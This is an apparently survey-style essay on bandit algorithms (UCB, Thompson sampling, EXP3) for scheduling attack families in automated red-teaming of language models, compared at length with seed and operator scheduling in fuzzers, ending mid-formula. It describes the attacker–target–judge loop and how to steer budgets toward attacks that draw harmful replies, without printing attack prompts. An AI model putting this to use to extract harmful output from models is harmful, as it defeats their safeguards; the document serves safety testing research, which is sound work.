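# Bandit scheduling of attack strategies in automated red-teaming of language models, and the limits of the comparison with fuzzing

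## Background: red-teaming, fuzzing and the problem of dividing a test budget

Automated red-teaming tests a language model with software that writes prompts meant to draw a harmful reply, sends them to the model and records which ones worked. Most such tools have several attack families, which are groups of prompts that share a method, such as role play or gradual escalation over several turns. Every attempt requires a call to the model and usually a second call to whatever scores the reply, so a tester with a fixed budget has to decide how many attempts each family gets.

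Software testers faced a similar problem in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Some used multi-armed bandit algorithms, which divide trials among options whose rewards are unknown in advance. Researchers have since tried the same algorithms on attacks against language models.

### The two loops

*STAR* (2024) follows the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, in defining red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. People can do this by hand, and often do it well. But *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that manual testing covers only a small share of the possible prompts and is hard to reproduce. A fixed list of test prompts allows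 fair comparison between models but misses whatever is not on the list. In an early attempt at automation, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to detect offensive text in the answers. This method found tens of thousands of offensive replies.

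The loop still has roughly that shape. An attacker, usually a language model itself, proposes a prompt, the target (the model under test) replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a failure. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) sets this out as a short algorithm with a budget of K attempts. It runs the current attack and stops if the judge marks it successful. Otherwise, it generates a criticism of the failed attempt, passes that to the attacker and runs the revised attack, continuing until the budget is used up. The judge in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) can be a language model, a fixed rule or a classifier. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses three language models from different developers as judges and counts an attack as successful only when at least two of them agree. The attack success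 rate is the share of attacks, or of tested behaviours, for which the judge records a harmful reply.

*Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common type of fuzzer, the coverage-guided greybox fuzzer. It starts with a collection of well-formed inputs called seeds, such as valid image files for a program that reads images. It picks a seed, mutates it and runs the program on the result. The mutations are crude. Those in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) include swapping blocks of bytes and overwriting a block with an entry from a dictionary.

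While the program runs, lightweight instrumentation records coverage, the parts of the code that the input executes. AFL, the fuzzer that made the method popular, stores coverage in a bitmap with entries for jumps between blocks of code, as *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) explains. The fuzzer adds any input that produces a new jump to the seeds, so that later mutations can build on it, and discards inputs that produce nothing new. When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused the crash. People sort through the crashes after the campaign, a stage that *Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing* (2019) calls triage.

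Each run tells a fuzzer whether the program crashed and which code was executed, known as coverage. Crashes are rare but hard to dispute, while coverage is available from every run. A red-teaming tool instead gets a judge's verdict, which can be wrong.

### The shared problem

On each loop, a fuzzer must pick a seed from its queue to mutate, and a red-teaming tool must pick an attack family to try. *AutoRISE*, for example, starts with nine attack techniques aimed at eight categories of harm, and uses adjustable weights to set how often each technique is tried. Such weights could be set by trying everything, but a hundred attacks on a thousand harmful requests already take 100,000 calls to the target. An even split spends much of the budget on families that the target nearly always refuses. Favoring whichever family did best in the first few attempts takes few calls, but that family may have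 done best by chance.

This is the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and must decide which to play next. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson on clinical trials, where the choice is which treatment to give each patient.

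Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the basic bandit problem. An algorithm has K arms to choose from and T rounds. In each round it pulls one arm and observes a reward between 0 and 1, but not the rewards the other arms would have given. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, unknown at the start, and each pull is an independent draw from it.

In red-teaming, an arm is an attack family, a pull is one attack sent to the target and scored, and the scheduler is the rule that picks the next arm. The reward is 1 if the judge records a harmful reply and 0 if not. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) follows this design, with ten attack styles as arms and a safety classifier's verdict as the reward.

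To compare schedulers, theorists use regret, the reward lost by comparison with always pulling the best arm:

R(T) = μ\*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, μ\* is the highest of these averages, and a₁, a₂, … are the arms the scheduler pulled. Suppose three families A, B and C succeed 60%, 50% and 25% of the time. A scheduler that has pulled A 20 times, B 6 times and C 4 times has a regret of 6 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.35 = 2.0, which means that on average it gets two fewer successes than 30 pulls of A would. Researchers use regret to study scheduling rules, but a tester can't calculate it during a campaign because the calculation requires the true success rates.

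### Five rules for choosing the next arm

**Round robin** pulls each arm in turn, without making assumptions about the rewards or using them. With the three families above, it loses an average of 0.15 successes per pull, or 45 over a campaign of 300 pulls, and the loss grows in proportion to the budget.

Always pulling the arm with the best record so far is an obvious improvement, but this greedy rule can permanently abandon the best arm. A family that succeeds 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing on its first attempt. If it fails, its average is zero, and it never gets a second pull as long as some other arm has succeeded at least once. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) calls this a suffix failure.

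**Epsilon-greedy** fixes the greedy rule by pulling a random arm with probability ε and the arm with the best average otherwise. Ziakas and colleagues set ε to 0.1. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) points out that with a constant ε the random pulls never stop, so regret keeps growing linearly. In the example the growth is slow, because once A is the clear leader the rule loses only 0.015 successes per pull on average.

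Auer and his co-authors also analyse a version in which ε shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of pulls so far. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of n. However, the schedule for shrinking ε requires a lower bound on the gap in average reward between the best arm and the runner-up, which a tester starting on a new model is unlikely to have. In their simulations of 100,000 pulls, the shrinking version almost always performed best when tuned to the problem, but its performance fell quickly without that tuning. Both versions assume that each arm's average reward stays constant.

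**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, needs no random pulls. It gives every arm an index and pulls the arm with the highest:

index of a = (average reward of a) + c·√(ln n / n_a)

where n is the number of pulls so far, n_a is how many of them went to arm a, and c sets the weight of the second term. With c = √2 this is UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues analysed. The scheduler tries every arm once and then follows the index. The second term is a bonus for thin evidence: it is large for an arm with few pulls, shrinks each time that arm gets another, and creeps up while the scheduler is busy elsewhere. As Slivkins puts the logic, an arm can have a high index because it has paid well or because it has had few trials, and either is a good reason to pull it.

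UCB1 assumes that rewards lie in a known range and that each arm has a fixed average. These assumptions are weaker than those of the textbook model. Auer and his co-authors note that rewards may be correlated across arms, and that successive rewards from one arm need not be independent, provided that the expected value of the next one stays the same whatever came before. In red-teaming, the theorem therefore still applies when two attack families tend to succeed on the same requests, but it does not cover a family whose success rate drifts during the campaign.

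The theorem itself bounds the expected regret of UCB1 after n pulls by

8·Σ(ln n / Δ) + (1 + π²/3)·ΣΔ

where Δ is the gap between an arm's average and the best one, and the sums run over the inferior arms. It pays to put numbers in. For the three families and a budget of 300 pulls the bound comes to about 589 lost successes, which is more than there are pulls. Even pulling C every single time would lose only 105. The bound drops below the loss from plain round robin at around 6,000 pulls. UCB1 may do far better than its bound, so this is no argument against using it. It does mean that for a campaign of a few hundred attacks the case for UCB1 has to come from trials, because the theorem is silent at that scale.

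**Thompson sampling**, the rule from the 1933 paper, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) describes the version for rewards of 0 or 1. Each arm starts with the flat distribution Beta(1, 1), on which every success rate is equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the distribution is Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which narrows around the observed success rate as results accumulate. Before each pull, the scheduler draws one random value from every arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest value. The probability of pulling an arm therefore equals the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best arm.

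Thompson sampling therefore wastes few trials on arms already known to be inferior. In a three-armed example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), it pulls the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, whereas epsilon-greedy would keep trying the second arm. The method assumes that each arm has a fixed probability of success. Agrawal and Goyal extend it to graded rewards with a small change, treating a score of 0.7, for example, as a success with probability 0.7.

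They also cite experiments in which Thompson sampling handled late or batched feedback better than other methods. This could matter a lot in red-teaming, where tools such as *AutoRISE* send many prompts at once. Standard UCB is deterministic, so it would assign a whole batch to one arm, while Thompson sampling spreads the batch across arms by making a new draw for each prompt.

**EXP3** drops the assumption of fixed success rates. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi motivate it with a rigged casino, where the owner sets the payout of every machine in every round and may do so with malice. Against such an owner any deterministic rule can fail badly: they show that for each one there is a sequence of payouts that leaves it at least n/2 behind the best arm after n rounds. The scheduler has to be unpredictable. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give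 every arm a weight w, equal to 1 at the start, and pull arm i with probability

p_i = (1 − γ)·w_i / (sum of all weights) + γ/K

The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, reserves some pulls for arms with low weights. After the pull, the scheduler divides the reward x by the probability of the arm it chose and updates that arm's weight:

w_i ← w_i·exp(γ·(x/p_i)/K)

Dividing by the probability of the pull corrects for the rewards that go unseen when an arm isn't pulled. If an arm has a one-in-ten chance of being pulled, its reward is seen only a tenth of the time, so each reward is multiplied by ten to make the estimate right on average. For example, with three arms and γ = 0.3, each arm starts with probability 1/3. If the first pull goes to A and succeeds, A's estimated reward is 3, its weight rises to about 1.35, and its probability rises to about 0.38, while the probabilities of B and C fall to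 about 0.31 each.

EXP3 assumes only that rewards lie in a known range. With γ tuned to the budget, its expected regret over T pulls of K arms is at most 2.63·√(T·K·ln K), or about 83 for 300 pulls of three arms. This regret is measured against the best single arm over the whole campaign. If A is best in the first half and C in the second, a scheduler can match the best single arm and still earn much less than one that switches from A to C at the right moment.

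### One step of UCB

Suppose a campaign has used 30 pulls. Family A has succeeded 12 times out of 20, B 3 times out of 6, and C once in 4. With c = √2 and ln 30 ≈ 3.40, the indices are:

| Family | Record | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/20 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| B | 3/6 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| C | 1/4 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.55 |

UCB pulls B next, although A has the best record. After twenty pulls, A's success rate is known fairly well, but after only six, B's could still be considerably higher than observed. C's bonus alone brings its index within 0.01 of B's. If the next attack from family B fails, B's index drops to 1.42 and UCB pulls C next. If it succeeds, B stays 0.002 ahead of C and gets another pull.

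The other rules would treat the same record differently. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would pull A with a probability of 93%. Thompson sampling would choose A about 61% of the time, B about 30% and C about 8%. With so little evidence, the next choice of strategy depends a good deal on the scheduler.

### Collecting successes or finding the best arm

All of this assumes that the tester wants many successful attacks. That is sometimes the aim, such as when a developer needs many examples of bad replies for retraining the model. But a tester may instead need to report which attack family the target resists least. Bandit researchers treat this as a separate problem, called best-arm identification. According to *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014), statisticians had been working on it under another name since the 1950s.

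Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the inferior treatment suffers for it, so results during the test matter. A company testing several face cream formulas cares only about the quality of the one it finally sells. The paper measures success in the second case by simple regret, the gap between the best arm and the arm the tester recommends at the end.

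The two goals conflict because a scheduler with low total regret gives inferior arms only a logarithmic number of pulls, and so gathers little evidence on whether they are inferior. Bubeck and his co-authors prove that the tighter a scheduler's guarantee on total regret, the larger its simple regret may be. Simple regret shrinks exponentially with the number of pulls under an even split, but no faster than a power of that number under UCB. Round robin, which splits pulls evenly, is therefore a good benchmark for identifying the best arm when the budget is large. For small and moderate budgets, they found cases in theory and in simulation where a UCB-type rule made the better recommendation.

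Red-teaming looks more like the face cream example, because a refused attack hurts nobody and uses one call to the target, just as a successful one does. A tester who stopped at the end of the 30-pull record and named A as the weak spot would have about a 39% chance of being wrong, assuming Thompson sampling's flat starting distributions. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models: learning on one set of requests and applying the result to another resembles best-arm identification, while learning throughout is regret minimisation.

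Whichever goal the tester has, the guarantees for these rules assume that each option works like a slot machine, with its own payout rate and payouts that are unmistakable. The success rate of a strategy such as role play depends on which harmful requests the tester picks, the model that writes the prompts, the judge, and the target, which its developer may patch halfway through the campaign. Which of the assumptions behind these rules still hold when the target is a language model?

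## How fuzzers use bandit algorithms

Fuzzing also breaks the slot-machine assumptions. New seeds turn up throughout a campaign, so the number of arms can grow, and most arms yield less and less as the fuzzer runs out of code that is easy to reach. Researchers have still used bandit algorithms for fuzzing since 2013, and one evaluation took more than 35 years of processor time. Their results are therefore useful for judging how much a bandit helps and how much overhead it adds.

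### From executed edges to a queue of seeds

AFL's coverage map records edges, which are jumps between basic blocks, so the measure is called edge coverage. A basic block is a stretch of instructions that runs from start to finish without branching. AFL hashes the addresses of an edge's two blocks to find the edge's entry in the map, where it counts how often the input took that edge. It sorts the counts into ranges (once, twice, three times, four to seven times and so on). An input becomes a seed if it reaches a new edge or pushes an edge's count into a new range.

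The map loses some information, as Wang, Song and Yin (2021) explain in *Reinforcement Learning-based Hierarchical Seed Scheduling for Greybox Fuzzing*. Two edges can hash to the same entry, which can make the fuzzer discard an input that reached a new edge. The map also doesn't record the order in which the edges ran.

Code coverage also doesn't register near misses. Suppose a program continues only if a four-byte number in the file has one particular value. A random number has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching, and matching three of the four bytes doesn't increase coverage. If the fuzzer tracks the bytes separately and keeps every partial match as a seed, about a thousand mutations aimed at the right bytes should be enough. But a finer measure counts more inputs as new, so the queue gets much longer and someone has to decide how to handle it.

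For each entry in its coverage map, AFL marks as favored the fastest and smallest input that reaches that entry, so there can never be more favored inputs than entries in the map. AFL also uses a power schedule, a formula that sets the chosen seed's energy, which is the number of mutants to make from it. The original formula scores a seed on its coverage, its speed, how recently the fuzzer found it and how many generations of mutation led to it.

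AFLFast, a modified AFL from 2016, shifts energy (the number of mutants generated from a seed) towards seeds on paths that few inputs have taken. If each mutant of a seed has probability p of reaching a particular new path, reaching it takes 1/p mutants on average, and energy far beyond that is wasted, but nobody knows p in advance. AFL++, the successor to AFL, has eight power schedules, six of them from AFLFast. All eight are fixed formulas based on counts and timings, and a bandit is worth using only if it outperforms them.

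### Seeds as arms

In 2013, Maverick Woo and three co-authors introduced the first bandit for fuzzing. They studied black-box fuzzing, where the fuzzer sees crashes but no coverage. Luo and colleagues report that the scheduler used EXP3 with a reward for each unique bug, which they consider impractical because bugs are so sparse that it hardly ever gets a reward. Woo and his co-authors also noticed that concentrating on one seed may just trigger the same crashes again. A red-teaming tool is in a similar position because it has no coverage either.

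With coverage available, the reward can be a new path through the program. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *EcoFuzz*, treat each seed as an arm and each mutant as a pull. Write p_ij for the probability that a mutant of seed i takes path j. When the fuzzer has found n paths, the chance that the next mutant of seed i finds a new one is

1 − (p_i1 + p_i2 + … + p_in)

Each new path adds a term to the sum, so a seed's chance of finding another can only fall. Each new path also adds a seed, and therefore an arm. EXP3 can handle changing rewards but assumes a fixed number of arms, so EcoFuzz doesn't use it. Plugging observed frequencies into the formula doesn't work either, because they cover only paths the fuzzer has already found. They therefore add up to 1, and the estimate is zero for every seed.

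EcoFuzz uses a rule of thumb instead. While some seeds are still untried, it takes them in order and gives each one at most the average number of runs that a new path has cost so far. Once it has tried them all, it ranks them by

1 − (f_ii / √i)

where f_ii is the share of seed i's mutants that took the same path as the seed itself, and i is the seed's place in the order of discovery. Recent seeds rank high, as do seeds whose mutants tend to go somewhere else. This has the vocabulary of a bandit, but the algorithm is closer to another hand-made schedule.

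EcoFuzz found 214% of the paths that AFL found, using 68% as many test cases, on 14 programs over 24 hours. But AFL is a weak baseline because it spends time on a slow pass that alters each input bit by bit, which EcoFuzz skips. EcoFuzz found only 10% more paths than FidgetyAFL, a version of AFL that also skips this pass, and it had no advantage over the updated AFLFast.

EcoFuzz matched the updated AFLFast with 35% fewer test cases. It offers only a modest gain for most fuzzing, where a run takes milliseconds and time is the main limit, and Yue and colleagues recommend it mainly for slow targets such as embedded devices. In red-teaming, each test case is a paid call to the target, so the same saving would be worth much more.

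A very fine coverage measure can also put too many seeds in the queue for the fuzzer to try each one properly. Wang and colleagues built AFL-Hier to deal with this by sorting the seeds into a tree, first by which functions they execute, then by which edges, and then by how close they come to satisfying comparisons like the four-byte check. The scheduler starts at the root and uses a version of UCB1 to choose a branch at each level. On one benchmark, it compared about 77 candidates per choice instead of 2,608 seeds.

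AFL-Hier rewards a seed for reaching rare features, where rarity is one divided by the number of test cases that have ever hit the feature. If four test cases have hit the rarest feature a seed's mutants reach, the reward at that level is 0.25, even though the mutants found nothing new. Counting only new coverage would eventually give nearly every seed a reward close to zero, and UCB1 can't rank arms whose rewards are all that low. Each new reward halves the weight of the older ones, because a feature becomes less rare as more inputs reach it.

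### T-Scheduler: one arm for each entry in the coverage map

Luo and colleagues avoid the growing number of arms by choosing different arms. In T-Scheduler, each arm is an entry in the coverage map, which has a fixed size. For simplicity, treat each entry as one edge. Pulling the arm means mutating the favored input for that edge. The scheduler works as follows:

1. Give every edge the counts α = 1 and β = 1, which is the flat starting distribution of Thompson sampling.
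2. Run a mutant. If it is interesting, for example because it reached new code, add 1 to α for every edge it executed. If it isn't, add 1 to β for those edges. Leave all other edges alone.
3. When it is time to choose again, draw a random value θ from Beta(α, β) for each edge.
4. Draw a second random value ψ from Beta(α + β, α²) for each edge, and multiply it by θ.
5. Pick the edge with the highest product and mutate its favored input.

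Steps 1, 3 and 5 are ordinary Thompson sampling. Step 2 differs because each input passes through many edges, so a single run updates many arms. Step 4 is the rarity correction.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the counts with a small program that takes two numbers, a and b. Line 2 checks whether a is above 10, line 3 whether a is above 20, and line 4 whether b is above 10. If all three checks succeed, line 5 triggers a bug. Each line represents an entry in the map.

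The first input, a = 15 and b = 0, reaches line 3 for the first time, so α for line 3 rises to 2. The second, a = 25 and b = 0, also reaches line 4, so α rises to 3 for line 3 and to 2 for line 4. The next two inputs fail the first check and change nothing for lines 3 to 5. The fifth, a = 25 and b = 5, goes through lines 3 and 4 again without reaching anything new, so β rises to 2 for both. The sixth, a = 25 and b = 25, reaches the bug on line 5, so α rises by 1 for all three lines.

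| Line | α | β | Average θ | Average ψ | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Line 3 scores the same as line 5 on θ alone because it got credit for all the discoveries further in. Every input that gets further has to pass through line 3, so its success is little help in deciding where to look next. According to Luo and colleagues, a scheduler that uses only θ tends to select the same few inputs repeatedly. The correction ranks line 5, the newest code, first.

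The average of ψ is (α + β) / (α² + α + β). It is small when many runs through an edge have made discoveries, and close to 1 when nearly all of them have found nothing. In the second case the product of θ and ψ is still small, because θ is small. With α = 2 and β = 200, for example, ψ averages 0.98 but the product averages only about 0.01.

Unlike EcoFuzz and AFL-Hier, T-Scheduler has no parameters to tune. Luo and colleagues also cite the theoretical guarantee that regret under Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of pulls. But that guarantee assumes fixed success probabilities, and they acknowledge that these change in a real campaign as the fuzzer discovers code, so the evidence for T-Scheduler comes from its trials.

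### What 35 years of processor time showed

Luo and colleagues compared T-Scheduler with 11 alternatives: the eight AFL++ schedules, AFL-Hier, K-Scheduler and TortoiseFuzz. They ran each one ten times on each of 35 programs, for 72 hours at a time. They counted bugs in 16 programs from Magma, a benchmark with known bugs, and measured coverage on 19 programs from Google's FuzzBench.

The table gives the main results for five schedulers. FAST was the default in AFL++. COE, a schedule from AFLFast, gives no energy to seeds on heavily used paths. "Bugs found" is the total across all ten trials, so the same bug can count up to ten times for each program.

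| Scheduler | Bugs found | Distinct bugs | Programs with best coverage (of 19, ties included) | Scheduling time per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Scheduler | 477 | 65 | 5 | 4,444 s |
| T-Scheduler, no rarity correction | 468 | 62 | 13 | 2,488 s |
| FAST (fixed formula) | 472 | 63 | 5 | 85 s |
| COE (fixed formula) | 459 | 65 | 16 | 49 s |
| AFL-Hier | not tested | not tested | 3 | 208 s |

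T-Scheduler found the most bugs, but only 1% more than FAST, or half a bug per trial across all 16 programs. On distinct bugs, speed and fewest missed bugs, it tied for first each time with one of the fixed schedules. Choosing a good fixed schedule over a bad one made a much larger difference in this test than replacing a good one with a bandit. QUAD, which also comes from AFLFast, found only 393 bugs.

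T-Scheduler and FAST differed greatly on some individual bugs, which the totals don't show. After 45 hours, T-Scheduler triggered nine bugs that FAST had missed. But FAST took only about five minutes on average to find a bug in the image library libpng that no version of T-Scheduler found in ten 72-hour runs.

Luo and colleagues write in their abstract that T-Scheduler improves on all 11 rivals in coverage, which is hard to reconcile with their results. COE had the best coverage, or tied for it, on 16 of the 19 programs. The closest version of T-Scheduler, which lacks the rarity correction, did so on 13. The version they recommend did so on 5, the same as FAST. When they measured coverage over the whole run rather than at the end, the uncorrected version tied with COE at 13 programs each.

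T-Scheduler's wide margins were over K-Scheduler, which found 176 bugs, and TortoiseFuzz, which found 238. These margins are weak evidence about bandit scheduling, because K-Scheduler failed to build on four of the 16 programs and both tools are based on the older AFL, while T-Scheduler runs inside AFL++. TortoiseFuzz was also slow. On the database program sqlite3, it ran 58 inputs per second, against more than 450 for T-Scheduler, and found no bugs.

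### Mutation operators as arms

A fuzzer also has to choose how to mutate the seed. It usually applies several operators at once, such as flipping a bit and inserting a fixed string. If the result reaches new code, it is unclear which operator should get the reward. Koike, Katsura and colleagues (2022) call this the credit assignment problem in *SLOPT*. A red-teaming tool that mixes role play with another attack family in one prompt would have the same problem.

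An earlier fuzzer that used Thompson sampling avoided the problem by fixing the number of operators per mutant. SLOPT picks one type of operator for each mutant and applies it several times in different places, so each mutant is one pull of one arm. A second bandit chooses the number of applications. The best number depends on the seed's length, so SLOPT keeps separate bandits for seeds of different lengths.

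Koike and colleagues found similar coverage whether or not they restricted each mutant to one operator, so the restriction doesn't appear to lose much from combining operators. They then added their bandits to AFL++, and the modified fuzzer covered more code than plain AFL++ on all ten FuzzBench programs they tried. In week-long runs on other programs, which AFL++ had already fuzzed for a long time, the modified fuzzer found 17 bugs, including three previously unknown vulnerabilities.

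This is better evidence for bandits than the T-Scheduler totals, because the effect was in the same direction on every program. It may help that the set of operators is fixed from the start, which is much closer to the textbook bandit problem than a growing queue of seeds.

### Whole programs as arms

Nikolić and Jain (2024), in *Fuzzing at Scale*, consider someone with 1,000 programs to test and one computer. Each program is an arm, and the reward is new coverage per unit of time. Every tenth of a second, the scheduler pauses the fuzzer that has been running longest and chooses a paused one to resume.

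They compared three bandits with round robin, which gives every program equal time. The simple and discounted bandits are both epsilon-greedy, but the discounted one gives recent coverage more weight. The third, Boian, cycles through several discount rates and raises the share of random choices from 1% to as much as 75% during the campaign, on the theory that past coverage becomes a worse guide as the code that is easy to reach gets covered.

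The tests used 1,000 Ubuntu programs, tested for an average of 15 minutes each, and 345 programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, tested for an average of an hour each. Nikolić and Jain scored each scheduler by its total coverage across all programs, and by the share of programs on which it beat round robin minus the share on which it lost, shown here in percentage points.

| Scheduler | Total coverage, Ubuntu | Total coverage, OSS-Fuzz | Wins minus losses, Ubuntu | Wins minus losses, OSS-Fuzz |
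|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bandit | +15% | +11% | −47 | −17 |
| Discounted bandit | +19% | +9% | −19 | −3 |
| Boian | +29% | +10% | +8 | +9 |

The paper's claim of up to 30% over equal time comes from Boian's total on the Ubuntu programs. Boian's gain on OSS-Fuzz was 10%, and the simple bandit did just as well. These figures are for AFL++. With the older AFL, Boian's gain on the Ubuntu programs was 41%.

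The right half of the table shows that the simple bandit did worse than round robin on most of the Ubuntu programs where the two differed, even though it raised total coverage by 15%. It spent its time on programs that were yielding a lot of new coverage and neglected the others. Boian also favored some programs heavily, giving one 119 seconds and another 8,878. It beat round robin on both total coverage and the program-by-program comparison, but only by 8 or 9 points on the latter.

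A tester who wants a minimum standard for every program should care more about the second measure. The same would go for a red-teamer who has to report on every attack family and can't just collect successes from the easiest one.

Nikolić and Jain ran each experiment only once, arguing that random variation averages out over the large number of programs. That seems reasonable for a 29% gain but less so for a margin of 8 points. They also used Boian to find 4,908 bugs in the Ubuntu programs. This shows that wide fuzzing works, but not how much the scheduler contributed, because they didn't run round robin for comparison.

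### How much of the gain comes from the bandit?

Fuzzers that use bandits usually change other things too, such as the coverage measure or the reward, but Wang and colleagues tested some parts of AFL-Hier separately. In two-hour runs on 180 small programs written for a hacking competition, AFL-Hier crashed 77 on average, compared with 64 for AFL and 61 for AFLFast. A version with the same kind of fine coverage measure but AFLFast's schedule crashed 62, so the gain seems to come from the scheduling.

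But AFL-Hier hardly depends on UCB's exploration bonus. A constant c sets the size of the bonus. In the paper's tests, the fuzzer crashed 76 programs on average with c at 1.4, 75 with c at 14, and 74 with c at zero, which removes the bonus. Most of its performance must therefore come from the tree and the rarity reward. AFL-Hier also multiplies each score by a separate rarity term, which pushes it towards neglected code even without the bonus.

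The advantage was also smaller on larger programs. A version built on AFL++ covered more code than plain AFL++ on 10 of 20 FuzzBench programs, but Wang and colleagues say it was not significantly better on most of the 20. They suspect their settings favor exploitation too much for large programs.

Few independent tests of these schedulers exist, so Luo and colleagues' test of AFL-Hier is valuable. They report that it more than doubled the overhead of the AFL++ scheduler "without any improvement in fuzzing outcomes". The overhead was still small, however. AFL-Hier spent 208 seconds a day on scheduling, about a quarter of one percent of the day, compared with 85 seconds for FAST and 74 minutes for T-Scheduler.

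The number of inputs the fuzzer runs matters more. AFL-Hier ran about 85 per second, T-Scheduler 94 and COE 85. COE had the best coverage of all at about the same speed as AFL-Hier, so speed can't explain AFL-Hier's poor results. FAST averaged 210 per second, but two small libraries account for much of that average.

The second part of the claim also has problems. On lcms, a color management library, AFL-Hier covered 67% more code than the next best scheduler. Some of its other runs look broken. Luo and colleagues also report coverage added up over time, which for the network tool curl is about 0.3 of the final coverage for every other scheduler but less than 0.002 for AFL-Hier.

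Coverage can't go down during a run, so AFL-Hier either found almost everything at the very end or, more likely, stopped running or logging within the first hour. The retest also used a version of AFL-Hier based on AFL, and Nikolić and Jain found that AFL++ covers 11% to 14% more than AFL under the same scheduler. The retest does undermine the idea that AFL-Hier is a clear improvement on large programs, but its developers had already said that it wasn't.

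The one difference between bandit algorithms that mattered was whether they were designed for an adversary. Wang and colleagues found that EXP3, an adversarial algorithm, did worse than UCB1. Koike and colleagues compared a range of algorithms in their own design, and the adversarial ones did worst. A program under test doesn't change its behavior to thwart the fuzzer, so EXP3 uses extra pulls to protect against a malicious opponent, with little benefit.

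Most of these papers report coverage, because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. Yue and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% more coverage brings 0.92% more bugs. But schedulers can rank differently on coverage and on bugs. COE covered more code than T-Scheduler but found fewer bugs in total. In the AFL-Hier experiments, lowering c from 1.4 to 0.014 cut coverage by 8% but reduced the number of programs crashed by only one on average. A small gain in coverage is therefore weak evidence that a scheduler will find more bugs.

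More elaborate learning has not helped so far. *Seed Scheduling in Fuzz Testing as a Markov Decision Process* (Cunha, Müller and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the bandit with deep reinforcement learning. A neural network received the whole coverage map and the time remaining, and chose which edge's favored input to mutate. Unlike a bandit, it could in principle plan ahead. In eight-hour runs on a program that extracts text from PDF files, the training never converged, and ordinary AFL++ covered about 4% more edges.

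That result comes from one program and a handful of runs, but Cunha and colleagues give a reason to expect the same elsewhere. Reinforcement learning normally trains on many short episodes, while a fuzzing campaign is one long episode in which the coverage map only fills up and the fuzzer never returns to an earlier state. They tried to create shorter episodes by splitting the seeds into groups, but this wasn't enough. A red-teaming campaign of a few hundred attacks would provide far less training data for such a network.

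## Attack families as arms: three schedulers tested on language models

Developers of a red-teaming tool have to decide what counts as an arm before they can use any of these algorithms. Fuzzers have obvious candidates, such as seeds, edges and mutation operators, but attacks on a language model are just text, with no built-in division into kinds. The simplest choice is to make each attack family an arm. Two research groups have tested such schedulers on language models, and a third has tested one with individual attacks as arms.

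### What goes into an arm

The scheduler only picks the family. A language model, or a random draw from a stored list, then supplies the prompt. The arm's success rate is therefore an average over all the prompts the family can produce and all the harmful requests the tester might combine with them. Treating that average like the payout rate of a slot machine assumes that the members of a family behave alike, that the families are distinct, and that every pull uses the same resources.

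The algorithms still work when members of a family behave differently, because each pull has a fixed chance of success as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. But a family's average success rate can hide the attack a tester most needs to find.

Suppose family A has ten variants, one that succeeds 90% of the time and nine that succeed 5% of the time. Family B has ten variants that each succeed 30% of the time. A's average is 13.5%, so B is the better arm, and a scheduler that always pulls B has no regret, even though an attacker who knew about the strong variant in A would use only that. After 28 random pulls of each family, A would typically have about 4 successes and B about 8. Thompson sampling would then pull A next only about 10% of the time, even though the strong variant had probably come up two or three times and nearly always worked.

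Real families can vary almost this much. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) prepared nine versions of one family by changing which models wrote the prompts, answered them and scored the answers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the versions' success rates ranged from 12% to 51%.

One remedy is to schedule in two stages. *Thompson Sampling for Bandits with Clustered Arms* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson, 2021) describes an algorithm that uses Thompson sampling to pick a group of arms and then an arm within it. It adds each result to the success and failure counts of both the group and the arm. If it kept returning to family A, it would choose the strong variant more often, and A's success rate would climb towards 90%. But the failures of the nine weak variants also count against A, so the scheduler may shift to other families before that happens.

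The guarantee for this method rules out the problem by assumption. It requires "strong dominance", which means that every arm in the best group beats every arm in every other group. Under that condition, expected regret over T pulls grows no faster than

√((A\* + K(1 + γ))·T·ln T)

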